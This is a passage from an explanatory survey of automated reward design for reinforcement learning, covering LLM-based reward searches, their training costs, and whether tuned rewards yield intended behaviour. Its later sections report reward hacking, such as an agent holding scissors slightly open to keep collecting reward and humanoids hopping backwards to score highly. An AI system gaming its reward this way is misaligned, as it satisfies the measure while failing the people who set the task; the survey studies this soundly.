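REvolve had come second to last in the comparison by Li and colleagues, well behind Eureka. The two studies used different tasks, language models and REvolve settings, any of which could explain the reversal. A designer therefore can't assume that the winner of one comparison will be best for a new task.

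### Which design choices help

The BIRD researchers also tested 30 individual design choices by adding them to Eureka, RDA and CARD on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped:

- *Checkpoint selection:* evaluate the version of the agent that earned the highest return on its own training reward, even if training later made it worse.
- *Summarised feedback:* give the language model a summary of the results.
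- *Task success as the score:* rank candidates by whether their agents complete the task.
- *A short history:* include the last four turns of the exchange in the model's instructions.

The four choices that appeared to help did not include Eureka's term-by-term feedback, the environment's source code, tips on writing rewards, or a larger population. These may still be useful, since their effects varied widely between tasks, and a choice that helps only in combination with others could easily look useless in such a test. With 30 choices and 95% confidence intervals, one of the four apparent benefits could also be due to chance.

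To see how far simple choices could go, the researchers tried 24 variations on RDA, using four robot-arm tasks. The result, ERA-U, adds five choices to RDA:

- The language model describes its design before writing the code.
- The program selects each agent's checkpoint by its return on its own training reward.
- The vision-language model gives a continuous score.
- It sees data on the state of the simulation as well as images.
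- The search keeps its current reward unless a new one beats it.

A second recipe, ERA-S, differs only in ranking the rewards by the reference reward, or by task success on Meta-World, instead of by the vision-language model's rating.

In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, ERA-S ranked first and ERA-U second across all 21 tasks, and both kept their places when the tasks used to develop them were excluded. Older methods still scored highest on seven of the 20 tasks that distinguished between the methods. The rankings are based on benchmark scores, and some high-scoring agents moved in ways that human raters judged unnatural.

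On the development tasks, ERA-U scored 0.21 higher than RDA, on a scale from 0 to 1. An earlier version with most of the same choices had scored only 0.01 higher. The final version added checkpoint selection, trained more agents and no longer ended training runs early, so the test can't show how much each change contributed.

### Why later rounds add less

In the BIRD comparison, most of the improvement came in the early rounds. The researchers suggest that this is because most of the rewards are weighted sums, and later rounds mainly adjust the weights rather than the terms. If so, the language model does much the same job as AutoRL's numerical search, but needs a training run for each adjustment. To avoid this, R* fits the numbers to recorded trajectories, while RF-Agent uses separate instructions for changing the structure and for changing the weights.

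The researchers also measured how far each round's best reward was from the reference reward, using EPIC, a distance that ignores potential-based shaping. EPIC is 0 for rewards with the same optimal policies and about 0.7 for unrelated ones. On the robot-arm tasks, the rewards from Eureka, RDA and CARD stayed at about 0.2. Across the 40 combinations of four methods and ten tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only one and rose in ten.

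Closeness to the reference reward also did not predict a better agent. This fits the earlier finding that the best training reward need not match the measure of success. This result is weaker evidence that later rounds only adjust weights, because a reward could gain or lose terms without changing its distance from the reference.

The researchers also tested whether feedback between rounds helped, by having Eureka write a total of 16 rewards either all at once or over several rounds. This made little difference on seven of the ten robot-arm tasks. On the other three, which were harder, writing all the rewards at once gave the worst results, so feedback seems to matter most when the first batch does not already contain a good reward.

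### Searching over observations as well

None of these reward searches changes the agent's observations. A reward for facing the rose bed would be of little use to a robot that cannot sense its direction, and a direction sensor might not help until the reward depends on direction. A search that changes either the reward or the observations, but not both at once, could reject both changes even though they would work well together.

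Park, Margolis and Agrawal (2024), in *Position: Automatic Environment Shaping is the Next Frontier in RL*, use "environment shaping" for all the choices engineers make to help an agent learn, including its observations, actions, starting positions, reward and the conditions that end an episode. In a simulated humanoid task, replacing the hand-designed reward with a sparse one lowered the score from 7,554 to 5,237. Replacing the hand-designed observations with the simulator's raw data lowered it to 0. An automatic reward search on such a benchmark therefore starts with much human design already in place.

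Park and colleagues then used Eureka with GPT-4 to design other parts of the environment for a four-legged robot. The human design scored 0.973 on a measure of how closely the robot follows commands.

| What Eureka designed | Score |
|---|---|
| Reward | 0.986 |
| Observations | 0.967 |
| Actions | 0.982 |
| Reward and observations | 0.196 |
| Reward and actions | 0.536 |
| All three | No working code |

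Eureka could match the human design for any one part but not for two parts together. In a separate test on three robot tasks, Park and colleagues switched one part at a time between its raw and human-designed versions. On every task, this search could get stuck at a design that only changing two or more parts together would improve.

Joint search over observations and rewards has since worked better. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Interfaces with Large Language Models* (Jaswal, Baghel and Chopra, 2026) presents LIMEN, which uses Claude Sonnet 4.6 to write candidate programs that each define both the observations and the reward. LIMEN trains three agents on each program that passes its initial checks. To keep varied designs, it groups candidates by the number of observations and the complexity of the reward code, and saves the best in each group.

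On three grid-world tasks, the best joint designs of rewards and observations succeeded in 99%, 99% and 85% of episodes. They reached 45% on a task where a robot arm follows a moving target, and 48% on one where a four-legged robot recovers from being pushed. Searching only over rewards reached 19% and 1% on the two harder grid tasks, where the agent needed better information about the relations between objects. Searching only over observations never succeeded on the robot-arm task, where the success signal was too sparse to learn from.

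LIMEN also made a useful change to the structure of a reward. An early design rewarded the four-legged robot for returning to its position only when it was upright. A later design removed that condition, so the robot could earn reward for moving back before it had fully regained its balance. Success rose from 32% to 55% during the search, although the observations changed too.

These results do not show that the problem Park and colleagues found has gone away. The tasks and language models were different, and joint search was not always the best option. On the robot-arm task, searching only over rewards achieved 70%, compared with 45% for joint search, a gap that Jaswal and colleagues attribute to overly complex observations. Joint search was also unreliable on the hardest grid task. Of five runs, two found designs with success rates of 76% and 69%, while the other three stayed below 10%.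 The 85% result came from retraining the better of those two designs for longer.

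## How much experience does automatic adjustment cost?

To test a candidate reward, a program has to train at least one agent on it. The basic cost of a search is therefore

total experience = candidates × seeds × steps per run

where the seeds are the different random starting points from which the program repeats each run. Suppose a search for the flower-bed penalty tries 40 values of w, trains three robots on each, and gives every robot a million steps. It uses 120 million steps, compared with one million for a single robot trained on a reward the designer already had.

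Stopping runs early or sharing experience between them lowers the total experience required, and testing the agents raises it slightly. Faust and colleagues tested each agent over 50 episodes. At 1,000 steps per episode, that adds 2.5% to a run of 2 million steps.

Halving the random error in a candidate reward's score by adding seeds takes four times as many runs. Training one agent per candidate and repeating only the best candidates reduces the total. For forty candidates, one seed each plus four more for the top five takes 60 runs, while five seeds each takes 200. The risk is discarding a good reward because its first run was unlucky.

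### Published budgets

The table lists the number of full training runs, or the equivalent in shorter runs. The tasks differ, so the numbers show the scale of each search but not which method is most efficient.

| Search | Full runs | Steps per run | Total steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faust and colleagues, SAC | up to 1,000 | 2 million | up to 2 billion |
| Dierkes and colleagues, Humanoid, PPO | 133 | 5.2 million | 700 million |
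| Dierkes and colleagues, Humanoid, SAC | 80 | 5.2 million | 420 million |
| *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, most tasks | 40 | 1 million | 40 million |
| The same benchmark, assistive robots | 40 | 20 million | 800 million |
| Li and colleagues, power grid | 128 | 10,240 | 1.3 million |
| Zheng and colleagues, one Atari game | 1 | 50 million | 50 million |

Dierkes and colleagues average each score over three seeds. If their budgets count each configuration once rather than once per seed, the totals are three times as high, about 2.1 billion steps for PPO and 1.3 billion for SAC.

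Li and colleagues use one seed per candidate, and on walking robots they try only 72 candidates. On the two-handed tasks, training a candidate takes about an hour on average, so a full search takes roughly 128 hours.

The last row is a gradient method, which adjusts the reward during a single run, so the experience it needs is not multiplied by the number of candidates. But a designer who tried several combinations of settings for each game, as Zheng and colleagues did, would need a full run for each combination.

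### Experience and elapsed time

A search can train many agents at once, so it may use far more experience than an ordinary run without taking proportionally longer. Faust and colleagues trained 100 agents at a time, so their search took only about ten times as long as one run.

A search that uses the scores of earlier candidates to choose later ones can't train them all at once. The 40 runs in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* come in five rounds of eight, so they take at least as long as five consecutive runs. Splitting a search into rounds doesn't always improve the result. On ten robot-arm tasks, Eureka did about as well on average with one round of 80 candidates as with ten rounds of eight. With 80 machines, the single round would take a tenth of the time.

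Elapsed time also depends on how much computing the learner does per step. In Lunar Lander, the PPO search by Dierkes and colleagues used the equivalent of 133 million steps and took about 4 hours, while the SAC search used 40 million steps and took about 60 hours. SAC updated its networks after every step, whereas PPO collected 1,024 steps before updating.

### Candidates that led nowhere

Much of this experience has no effect on the final reward. Li and colleagues pooled 684 candidates from tree searches on seven two-handed tasks and found that 77% neither improved on the best reward so far nor appeared in a later prompt to the language model. Training those candidates took about an hour each, or more than 500 hours in total.

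Some of these failures are unavoidable. The searches averaged 98 candidates per task, and in a random sequence of 98 scores, only about five would be higher than every score before them. A search can still learn from the failures if it keeps records of them, as ARBO does. ARBO's average success rate after 64 candidates was already higher than any other method's after 128, but it processed about 25 million tokens per search.

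### Cheaper ways to compare candidates

Short trials, like those in DEHB, reduce the steps spent on poor candidates. Suppose a program trains 81 candidates for a ninth of a full run, retrains the best 27 for a third, and gives only the best nine a full run. Each stage uses as many steps as nine full runs, so the search uses the equivalent of 27 full runs, instead of the 81 needed to train every candidate fully.

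*ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) describes a program that keeps a separate policy for each candidate reward and trains one policy at a time, in slices of a hundredth of a normal run. After each slice, the program scores that policy on the task metric and chooses which one to train next, rather than following a fixed sequence of trials.

In the version that worked best, the next slice goes to the candidate with the lowest value of

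d√n

Here n is the number of slices the candidate has received, and d is a penalty that starts equal for all candidates. If a candidate's average score is too far below the best rival's, even after an allowance for uncertainty, the program doubles that candidate's d. A candidate with d = 1 reaches d√n = 4 after 16 slices, while one with d = 2 reaches it after four. Each doubling therefore cuts a candidate's share of the training to about a quarter of what it was, but never to zero.

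Zhang and colleagues tested this on six simulated control tasks, with 4, 8 or 16 candidate rewards at a time and total budgets of 5, 10 or 15 ordinary runs. The baseline was the usual approach, which trains each candidate for a full run. At the largest budget, ORSO's average task score was 56% higher than the baseline's. ORSO also needed up to eight times less computing than the baseline to match agents trained on human-designed rewards. The baseline needed up to eight graphics processors in parallel to match ORSO's speed.

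In a harder test, ORSO had to choose among 96 candidate rewards for the Ant task with a budget of 15 runs, or about 16% of a run per candidate. It still found an effective reward, while greedier selection rules did not, on average, beat the human-designed one.

The accompanying proof assumes that, after any equal amount of training, the best candidate reward has a higher total score so far than every other candidate. It therefore doesn't cover a reward that starts behind and later overtakes the others, which is the case where early scores are misleading.

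Candidate reward functions can also share experience. The environment's response to an action doesn't depend on the reward function, so a program can recalculate the reward for a recorded transition under a different function. LaRes, a system described in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, uses this method to train several agents on one shared store of transitions. The method suits SAC and other algorithms that reuse old experience, but not PPO.

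A *warm start* begins each run from an earlier policy instead of from scratch. In the same paper's tests of individual design choices, warm starts showed no clear benefit. Training fewer candidates was more promising. CARD, which trained at most one candidate per round, used about a tenth of the other methods' steps. It performed worse, but by less than the researchers expected given so many fewer steps.

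### What a good shaping function saves later

A search may still be worthwhile if later agents learn faster with the reward it finds. *Unpacking Reward Shaping* (Gupta, Zhai and colleagues, 2022; not the team that developed BARFI) proves that shaping can reduce the experience an agent needs. The proof applies to UCBVI-Shaped, a modified version of an algorithm that keeps a table of values and gives a bonus to actions it has rarely tried. Without shaping, such an algorithm may have to visit every state.

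The designer supplies a rough estimate of each state's value, Ṽ(s), and a factor β large enough that the true optimal value never exceeds βṼ(s). The algorithm uses the estimate to scale its bonuses and caps its own value estimate for each state at βṼ(s). Suppose a robot starts in the middle of a maze. If the cap is no more than 2 everywhere on the left, and the route on the right is worth 5, the robot soon stops turning left and never has to explore the rest of that half.

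Gupta and colleagues measure the cost of learning by *regret*, the total return the agent loses compared with an optimal agent. Leaving out logarithmic factors and a term that grows more slowly, their upper bound after n episodes is proportional to

H · βṼ_max · √(S · A · n)

where H is the length of an episode, Ṽ_max is the highest estimate, S is the number of states that the estimate cannot rule out, and A is the number of actions. Dividing by n gives the average loss per episode. To bring that average below a chosen level, the number of episodes has to grow in proportion to S and to the square of βṼ_max. Ruling out half the maze therefore halves the number of episodes the bound requires.

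In simulations, shaping helped a lot when the agent started in the middle of a double corridor, with the goal at one end and many useless states at the other. It helped much less in a single corridor, where the agent had little to rule out.

These results show how shaping can reduce the experience an agent needs, but they don't predict how much a tuned reward will reduce it for a PPO agent. The estimates are distorted versions of the true optimal values, which a designer would not have. The algorithm also uses the estimates to direct exploration and limit its values, rather than adding them to the reward.

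The gate that opens after 20 correct moves is an extreme case, because random moves would almost never open it. If a reward marked each correct move and a wrong move ended the attempt, an agent that never repeated a mistake would need at most 61 attempts, but a designer would already have to know the sequence to write that reward.

### Breaking even

Let C be the experience used by the search. Let T₀ be the number of steps an agent needs to reach the required score with the original reward, and T₁ the number it needs with the tuned one. The search has paid for itself after m later runs if

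m ≥ C / (T₀ − T₁)

Suppose T₀ is 5 million and T₁ is 1 million, and the tuned reward works equally well in every later run. Each run then saves 4 million steps:

| Search | Cost in steps | Later runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Slices worth 10 runs of 1 million | 10 million | 3 |
| 40 runs of 1 million | 40 million | 10 |
| 1,000 runs of 2 million | 2 billion | 500 |

The break-even point depends heavily on the assumed saving. If the tuned reward saves only half a million steps per run, it takes 80 later runs to make up for the steps used in the 40-run search.

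Automatic adjustment is also more likely to save experience overall if the reward can be reused. The weights that Hu and colleagues learned helped new cartpole agents, but in the study by Booth and colleagues, the rankings of rewards changed with the learner. Reuse is therefore safest when the task, environment and learner all stay nearly the same. A designer who has to repeat the search for every new robot may never save as much experience as the searches use.

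The comparison should also include the runs a person would use to tune the reward by hand. If an engineer would have trained 15 agents, the 40-run search uses only 25 extra runs, and it makes up for them after seven later runs.

For some tasks, such as the two-handed ones, agents learn almost nothing from the original reward, so T₀ has no useful value. The designer then has to decide whether a working agent justifies the experience the search requires, even if no later agent uses the reward.

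### Simulators, robots and people

These budgets are practical in a fast simulator. The PPO search in Lunar Lander ran at least 9,000 steps per second. A physical robot that acts ten times a second would need 28 hours for a million steps, 46 days for 40 million and more than six years for 2 billion. These times exclude charging, repairs and carrying the robot back to its starting position.

A search also trains agents on untested rewards, so some agents will behave badly. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, an agent trained to scratch a patient's itch pressed on the simulated arm with more than 3,000 newtons of force, enough to cause severe pain. In a simulator, the designer can discard that agent and try another reward.

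When a robot trains around real people, the harm grows with the amount of experience it collects. If it injured someone once in every 100,000 steps, a single run of a million steps would cause ten injuries, and a search with 40 such runs would cause 400. The break-even formula doesn't apply here, because faster training later cannot make up for the injuries.

One compromise is to search in simulation and test only the finished agents on the real robot. DrEureka, an extension of Eureka, first finds a reward in simulation, then finds the range of physical conditions, such as friction, in which the resulting agent still succeeds. A language model uses those ranges to vary the conditions for further training, and the researchers compare the new agents on the real robot. This needs far less physical experience, but the reward is still selected by its results in simulation. If the simulator models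 the robot badly, the search may discard a reward that would have worked better in reality, and the final tests would not reveal the mistake.

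## Does an automatically tuned reward produce the behaviour that was intended?

An outer loop keeps the reward whose agent scores highest on M, so M now defines success instead of the reward function. The search doesn't select for behaviour that M doesn't measure, so that behaviour is left to chance. Hazra and colleagues describe a chicken-and-egg dilemma in which a designer who could write a good measure of the finished behaviour could arguably write a good reward just as easily.

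But M is easier to write than a reward. The designer of a reward has to foresee how numbers for single steps add up and whether a learner will receive them often enough to improve. M only has to rank finished agents. It can cover an entire episode or a hundred of them, so a designer can ask for 95 arrivals in 100 walks without working out how many steps a failed walk should count for. It can also include averages, limits on risk and conditions on history that no Markov reward expresses. Correcting M takes little compute, because the designer can apply the new version to agents that the search has already trained.

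The metric in the study by Booth and colleagues, the number of steps without hunger, can be stated in one line, but more than half of the participants wrote a reward that failed it in at least one layout. In the AutoRL experiments, plain distance or height worked about as well as the standard returns, which combine several terms with hand-picked weights. People can also recognise bad behaviour without being able to define good behaviour. *Iterative Reward Shaping using Human Feedback for Correcting Reward Misspecification* (Gajcin, McCarthy and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of driving, where a full reward is hard to write but anyone can see that a car is going too fast.

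However, a metric that is easy to state can still be incomplete. The flower-bed example shows how much even a correct metric can leave unspecified.

### Two more maps

On the first map, M was 1 for reaching the door without touching the flowers. Every w above 2 achieved this score, so a search could return 3 or 300. Two further maps show a problem with each value. On all three maps, the direct route takes three steps, one of them on the flower bed.

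| Steps the detour adds | Return of detour | Return of direct route, w = 3 | Return of direct route, w = 300 | Intended route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | −5 | −6 | −303 | Detour |
| 6 | −9 | −6 | −303 | Detour |
| 17 | −20 | −6 | −303 | Direct |

With w = 3, the robot wrongly crosses the bed when the detour adds 6 steps. With w = 300, it wrongly takes the detour that adds 17.

Suppose a search draws w at random between 0 and 300 and stops at the first perfect score. On the first map alone, it has about one chance in 300 of stopping at a value between 10 and 11, where the designer's rule lies. If M includes all three maps, a perfect score requires a w between 6 and 17, and the chance rises to one in 11. Adding a hundred more maps with two-step detours would not raise the chance further. Test environments are useful when they lie just on either side of the line between what the designer would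 accept and refuse.

They also have to vary in ways that the designer may not have thought of. The twenty maps from the earlier search fix w between 10 and 11, but only for beds one tile wide. If the direct route crosses two tiles, the total penalty is 2w, and the ten-step rule requires a w between 5 and 5.5. Once M includes both kinds of bed, no single w scores perfectly, which shows the designer that the shaping term has the wrong form. A penalty for each step from the path onto the bed, instead of for each tile, would work for both widths. Abel and colleagues proved a related result, that a reward that depends only on the state can express a task in one environment but fail to express it in another.

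### High scores and strange behaviour

Robot benchmarks leave similar gaps. For *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two of the researchers rated 257 clips of trained agents on 22 tasks, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They rated completion (whether the agent did the task) and naturalness (whether it did the task the way the rater expected). Where both rated the same clips, their rank correlation was 0.83 for completion but only 0.54 for naturalness.

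The rank correlation between the benchmark scores and the completion ratings was 0.78 for robot arms on Meta-World, 0.57 for the MuJoCo tasks, 0.36 for assistive robots and 0.26 for humanoids.

The humanoid tasks were walking and crawling. Of 67 trained agents, nine scored above 75% on the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. To test whether reinforcement learning was the cause, the researchers wrote two controllers by hand, which hopped along facing backwards or rocked in place. These earned about as much reward as the nine trained agents, so the problem was the reference reward. Among the assistive robots, the agent that pressed on a patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons also scored at least 75% on its reference reward, but it did poorly on the benchmark's separate score for human preferences.

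A designer who wants a humanoid to cover ground quickly may not care whether it moves naturally, but almost anyone who asks it to walk would not want it to hop backwards. The raters gave humanoids the lowest naturalness score in 70 of 73 ratings. Across all tasks, 11 of the 75 clips with high completion ratings (15%) had low naturalness ratings. Both raters had worked on the paper, and they chose clips to cover a range of scores, so these figures don't show how often a typical search produces such agents.

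Faust and colleagues also saw behaviour on video that their scores did not reveal. On the task where a humanoid has to stand up, the only agent that stood up fully was a SAC agent whose reward AutoRL had tuned for the standard return, and it kept falling down and standing up again. The SAC agent tuned for height rose steadily, but only to a crouch just above kneeling. Neither agent did what people ordinarily mean by standing up. The repeated falling may have been a failure to balance rather than a way of exploiting the score, but a designer who looked only at the return would not have known about it.

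### Gamed rewards

An agent can also exploit R when M is sound. In *Causal Reward World Models*, Yang, Tong and colleagues (2026) examined rewards that two automatic methods generated for 20 tasks with simulated robot hands. Agents earned high reward while failing the task with 10.4% of the rewards from Eureka and 4.7% of those from URDP, which combines a language model with a numerical search. In one task, the hands had to open a pair of scissors, and the reward included a term for open scissors. The agent held them slightly open and kept collecting reward without finishing the task.

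Another 21.2% of Eureka's rewards and 12.6% of URDP's gave the agent no useful guidance, so the agent's reward and success rate both stayed near zero. Yang and colleagues counted these cases to support their own method, and their count covers only one family of tasks.

These figures partly support using the outer loop. At Eureka's rate, a single reward would have about a one in ten chance of being gamed, and a batch of 16 would contain at least one gamed reward about 83% of the time if each carried the same independent risk. A search that scores agents by task success would discard the reward that left the scissors unopened, because its agent would score poorly. But it can't filter out a reward that makes the humanoid hop backwards if hopping backwards scores well on M.

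### Letting people score the agents

If no formula captures the intention, people can watch the agents and supply the score themselves. In REvolve, the evolutionary search by Hazra and colleagues, each generation trains 16 agents, one on each of 16 rewards. Ten people then compare 20 pairs of 30- to 40-second videos apiece and choose the behaviour they prefer or declare a tie. Over seven generations, this comes to 1,400 comparisons. The program turns the choices into Elo ratings, the chess system in which every player starts at the same rating and gains points by winning. The evaluators also tick boxes for what they liked and what needs work, and the language model receives this feedback when it revises a reward.

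Hazra and colleagues ran REvolve and Eureka both with human feedback and with a written metric. A fresh group of people then compared the best agents from each search and gave them these Elo ratings:

| Source of the behaviour | Driving | Humanoid running | Robot hand opening a door |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human driver | 1586 | – | – |
| REvolve, human feedback | 1575 | 1586 | 1594 |
| REvolve, written metric | 1529 | 1514 | 1524 |
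| Eureka, human feedback | 1499 | 1557 | 1522 |
| Eureka, written metric | 1411 | 1434 | 1443 |
| Expert-designed reward | 1397 | 1407 | 1415 |

Human feedback improved the rating for both methods on all three tasks. REvolve gained 46 to 72 points, which by the usual Elo formula means winning about 57% to 60% of comparisons.

Agents from searches with human feedback also scored higher on the written metrics, even though the other searches had selected for those metrics directly. The evaluators' comments may therefore have helped as much as their preferences did. The evidence is weak because each search ran with only two random seeds. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* also reports good results for REvolve, but they don't strengthen this evidence because benchmark scores replaced the human evaluators.

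A reward that people approve of in one environment may work badly in another. Hazra and colleagues took the best driving reward from REvolve and used it to train new agents in two unfamiliar settings. In a new landscape with similar traffic, the car drove an average of 1,146 steps out of 1,500, compared with 759 with Eureka's reward. In heavier traffic, where other cars changed course, it lasted 135 steps out of 1,000, while a human driver completed all 1,000. The researchers suspect that the car's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, so the reward may not be the cause.

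Human evaluators can judge only what a video shows. On the assistive tasks in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, the raters gave an average completion score of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the benchmark gave 0.24. From the camera's distance, they often couldn't tell whether the tool was touching the patient or how hard it was pressing. A vision-language model that judged the clips had the same limitation, and on high-scoring agents its ratings differed from the benchmark by about 0.42 on average, compared with about 0.23 for the human raters. A search that relies on such a judge would therefore get its least reliable scores when choosing between good agents.

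### Marking what went wrong

Gajcin and colleagues ask the user for corrections instead of comparisons. Their method, ITERS, starts from a reward that may be wrong and trains the agent for a while. It then shows the user the ten episodes that scored best under the current reward. The user marks any stretch of unwanted behaviour and explains what was wrong with it by pointing to a feature such as speed, to particular actions, or to a rule such as "more than five orders in a week".

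The program makes 10,000 variants of each marked stretch, keeping what the user pointed to and randomising the rest. A neural network learns from these variants to recognise similar behaviour, and its output becomes a penalty in the next round of training. Stretches that the user marks repeatedly get a larger penalty. The penalty depends on several recent steps, so it can cover behaviour that a reward based only on the current state and action cannot.

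In one grid test, reaching the goal earned 1, each step forward earned −1 and turning earned 0. Walking to the goal returned at most 0, so the agent turned on the spot forever. ITERS corrected this after an average of three marks, and the agent went to the goal. It needed an average of 4.34 marks in a stock-ordering task where the reward left out delivery costs. On a simulated motorway, where the reward did not penalise changing lanes, it needed about 123, because a car can change lanes too often in many different ways.

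These numbers probably understate the effort for a real user. A program supplied all the marks, following a fixed rule such as marking every five-step stretch with more than two lane changes. A person might overlook some of these or change their mind about what counts. The researchers also had to choose the penalty's weight by hand. On the grid, weights of 0.01 and 0.05 were too small to correct the agent within 50 rounds, and 0.2 worked more slowly than 0.1.

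### Treating the written reward as evidence

Comparisons and corrections both require someone to have seen the behaviour. *Inverse Reward Design*, by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, deals with situations the designer never considered. In its main example, a designer rewards a robot for reaching a target and for keeping to dirt paths instead of grass. The designer never thinks of lava, and the training map has none. A robot that optimises the reward exactly as written may drive through lava when it encounters some.

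The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour, as judged by their true reward, in the environment they had in mind. The robot can therefore infer which true rewards would explain the written one. A reward with a heavy penalty for lava would have produced the same behaviour on the training map, so the robot must treat it as equally plausible.

The flower-bed example shows the calculation. Suppose the designer was choosing between w = 1 and w = 3 for the first map and wrote 3. If the true penalty is w, and the β in the formula that Ratner and colleagues used is 1, the probability of that choice is

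1/(1 + e^(−(w − 2)))

The probability of the written reward is 0.27 if the true penalty is 1, 0.73 if it is 3, 0.9998 if it is 10.5, and practically 1 if it is 300. The written reward is therefore evidence against a true penalty of 1, but it barely distinguishes 10.5 from 300.

The robot then plans cautiously. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes the aim as avoiding actions whose reward varies widely across the plausible weights. One way to do this is to choose the route with the best worst-case return. If the plausible penalties are 3, 10.5 and 300, the worst-case return for the direct route is −303, so the robot takes the detour that adds 6 steps, as intended. But it also takes the detour that adds 17, which the designer would have refused. *Inverse Reward Design* acknowledges that a robot that avoids unfamiliar things will avoid good ones too, such as a pot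 of gold.

In simulation, robots using the method entered lava less often than robots that followed the written reward literally, even when they had no direct indicator for lava, only 50 raw measurements per tile. Both did worse when a classifier first labelled each tile as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for a target, which misled the robots that followed the reward literally. The robots using the method drew their conclusions from routes planned on the labels, and the labels are not a weighted sum of the raw measurements.

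Another test modelled reward hacking with two sensors that gave matching readings for every tile in training. On the test map, lava produced the reading for a target on one sensor and the reading for grass on the other. The cautious robot went to a tile that read as a target on both sensors.

These tests involved no outside designers, so they don't show how well the assumption fits the mistakes people make. The method also requires the true reward to be among its candidates, and it was limited to weighted sums of features. It has to solve a planning problem for each candidate reward, which takes a lot of computation in complex environments.

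### Asking the designer about the right cases

The robot could also use its uncertainty to decide what to ask. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) has the designer choose between reward functions. Gajcin and colleagues object that this requires the designer to know all the reward's components in advance and to understand how they affect the agent.

In *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (He and Dragan, 2021), a program proposes the new environment that is expected to most reduce its uncertainty about the true reward. The designer writes a reward that works in that environment, and the program uses it to update its estimate of the true reward.

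For the flower bed, suppose the program has narrowed w only to between 2 and 20. Another map with a two-step detour would not narrow this range further. On a map where the detour adds 11 steps, the designer wants the robot to cross, so w must be below 11. Three more maps, with detours of 6, 9 and 10 extra steps, put w between 10 and 11. These four well-chosen maps give the same result as the twenty in the earlier search.

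He and Dragan tested the method with 14 robotics experts from their own institution, who designed rewards for a simulated car merging into another lane. Each expert worked through four environments. The program chose these to be informative, picked them at random, or took the ones with the most vehicles and obstacles close to the car. The researchers counted seven kinds of violation, such as collisions and leaving the road, in environments the experts had not seen. Rewards designed in the informative environments led to the fewest violations on average.

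Crowded environments were less useful because they tended to repeat difficulties the experts had already handled. Some of the most useful environments looked easy, including a fairly empty road with two other cars where the current reward led to a crash.

The program also found failures that the seven criteria did not cover. In several environments that the experts rated as clear edge cases, the car narrowly avoided a collision without breaking any of the criteria, so a search for violations alone would have counted those drives as successes.
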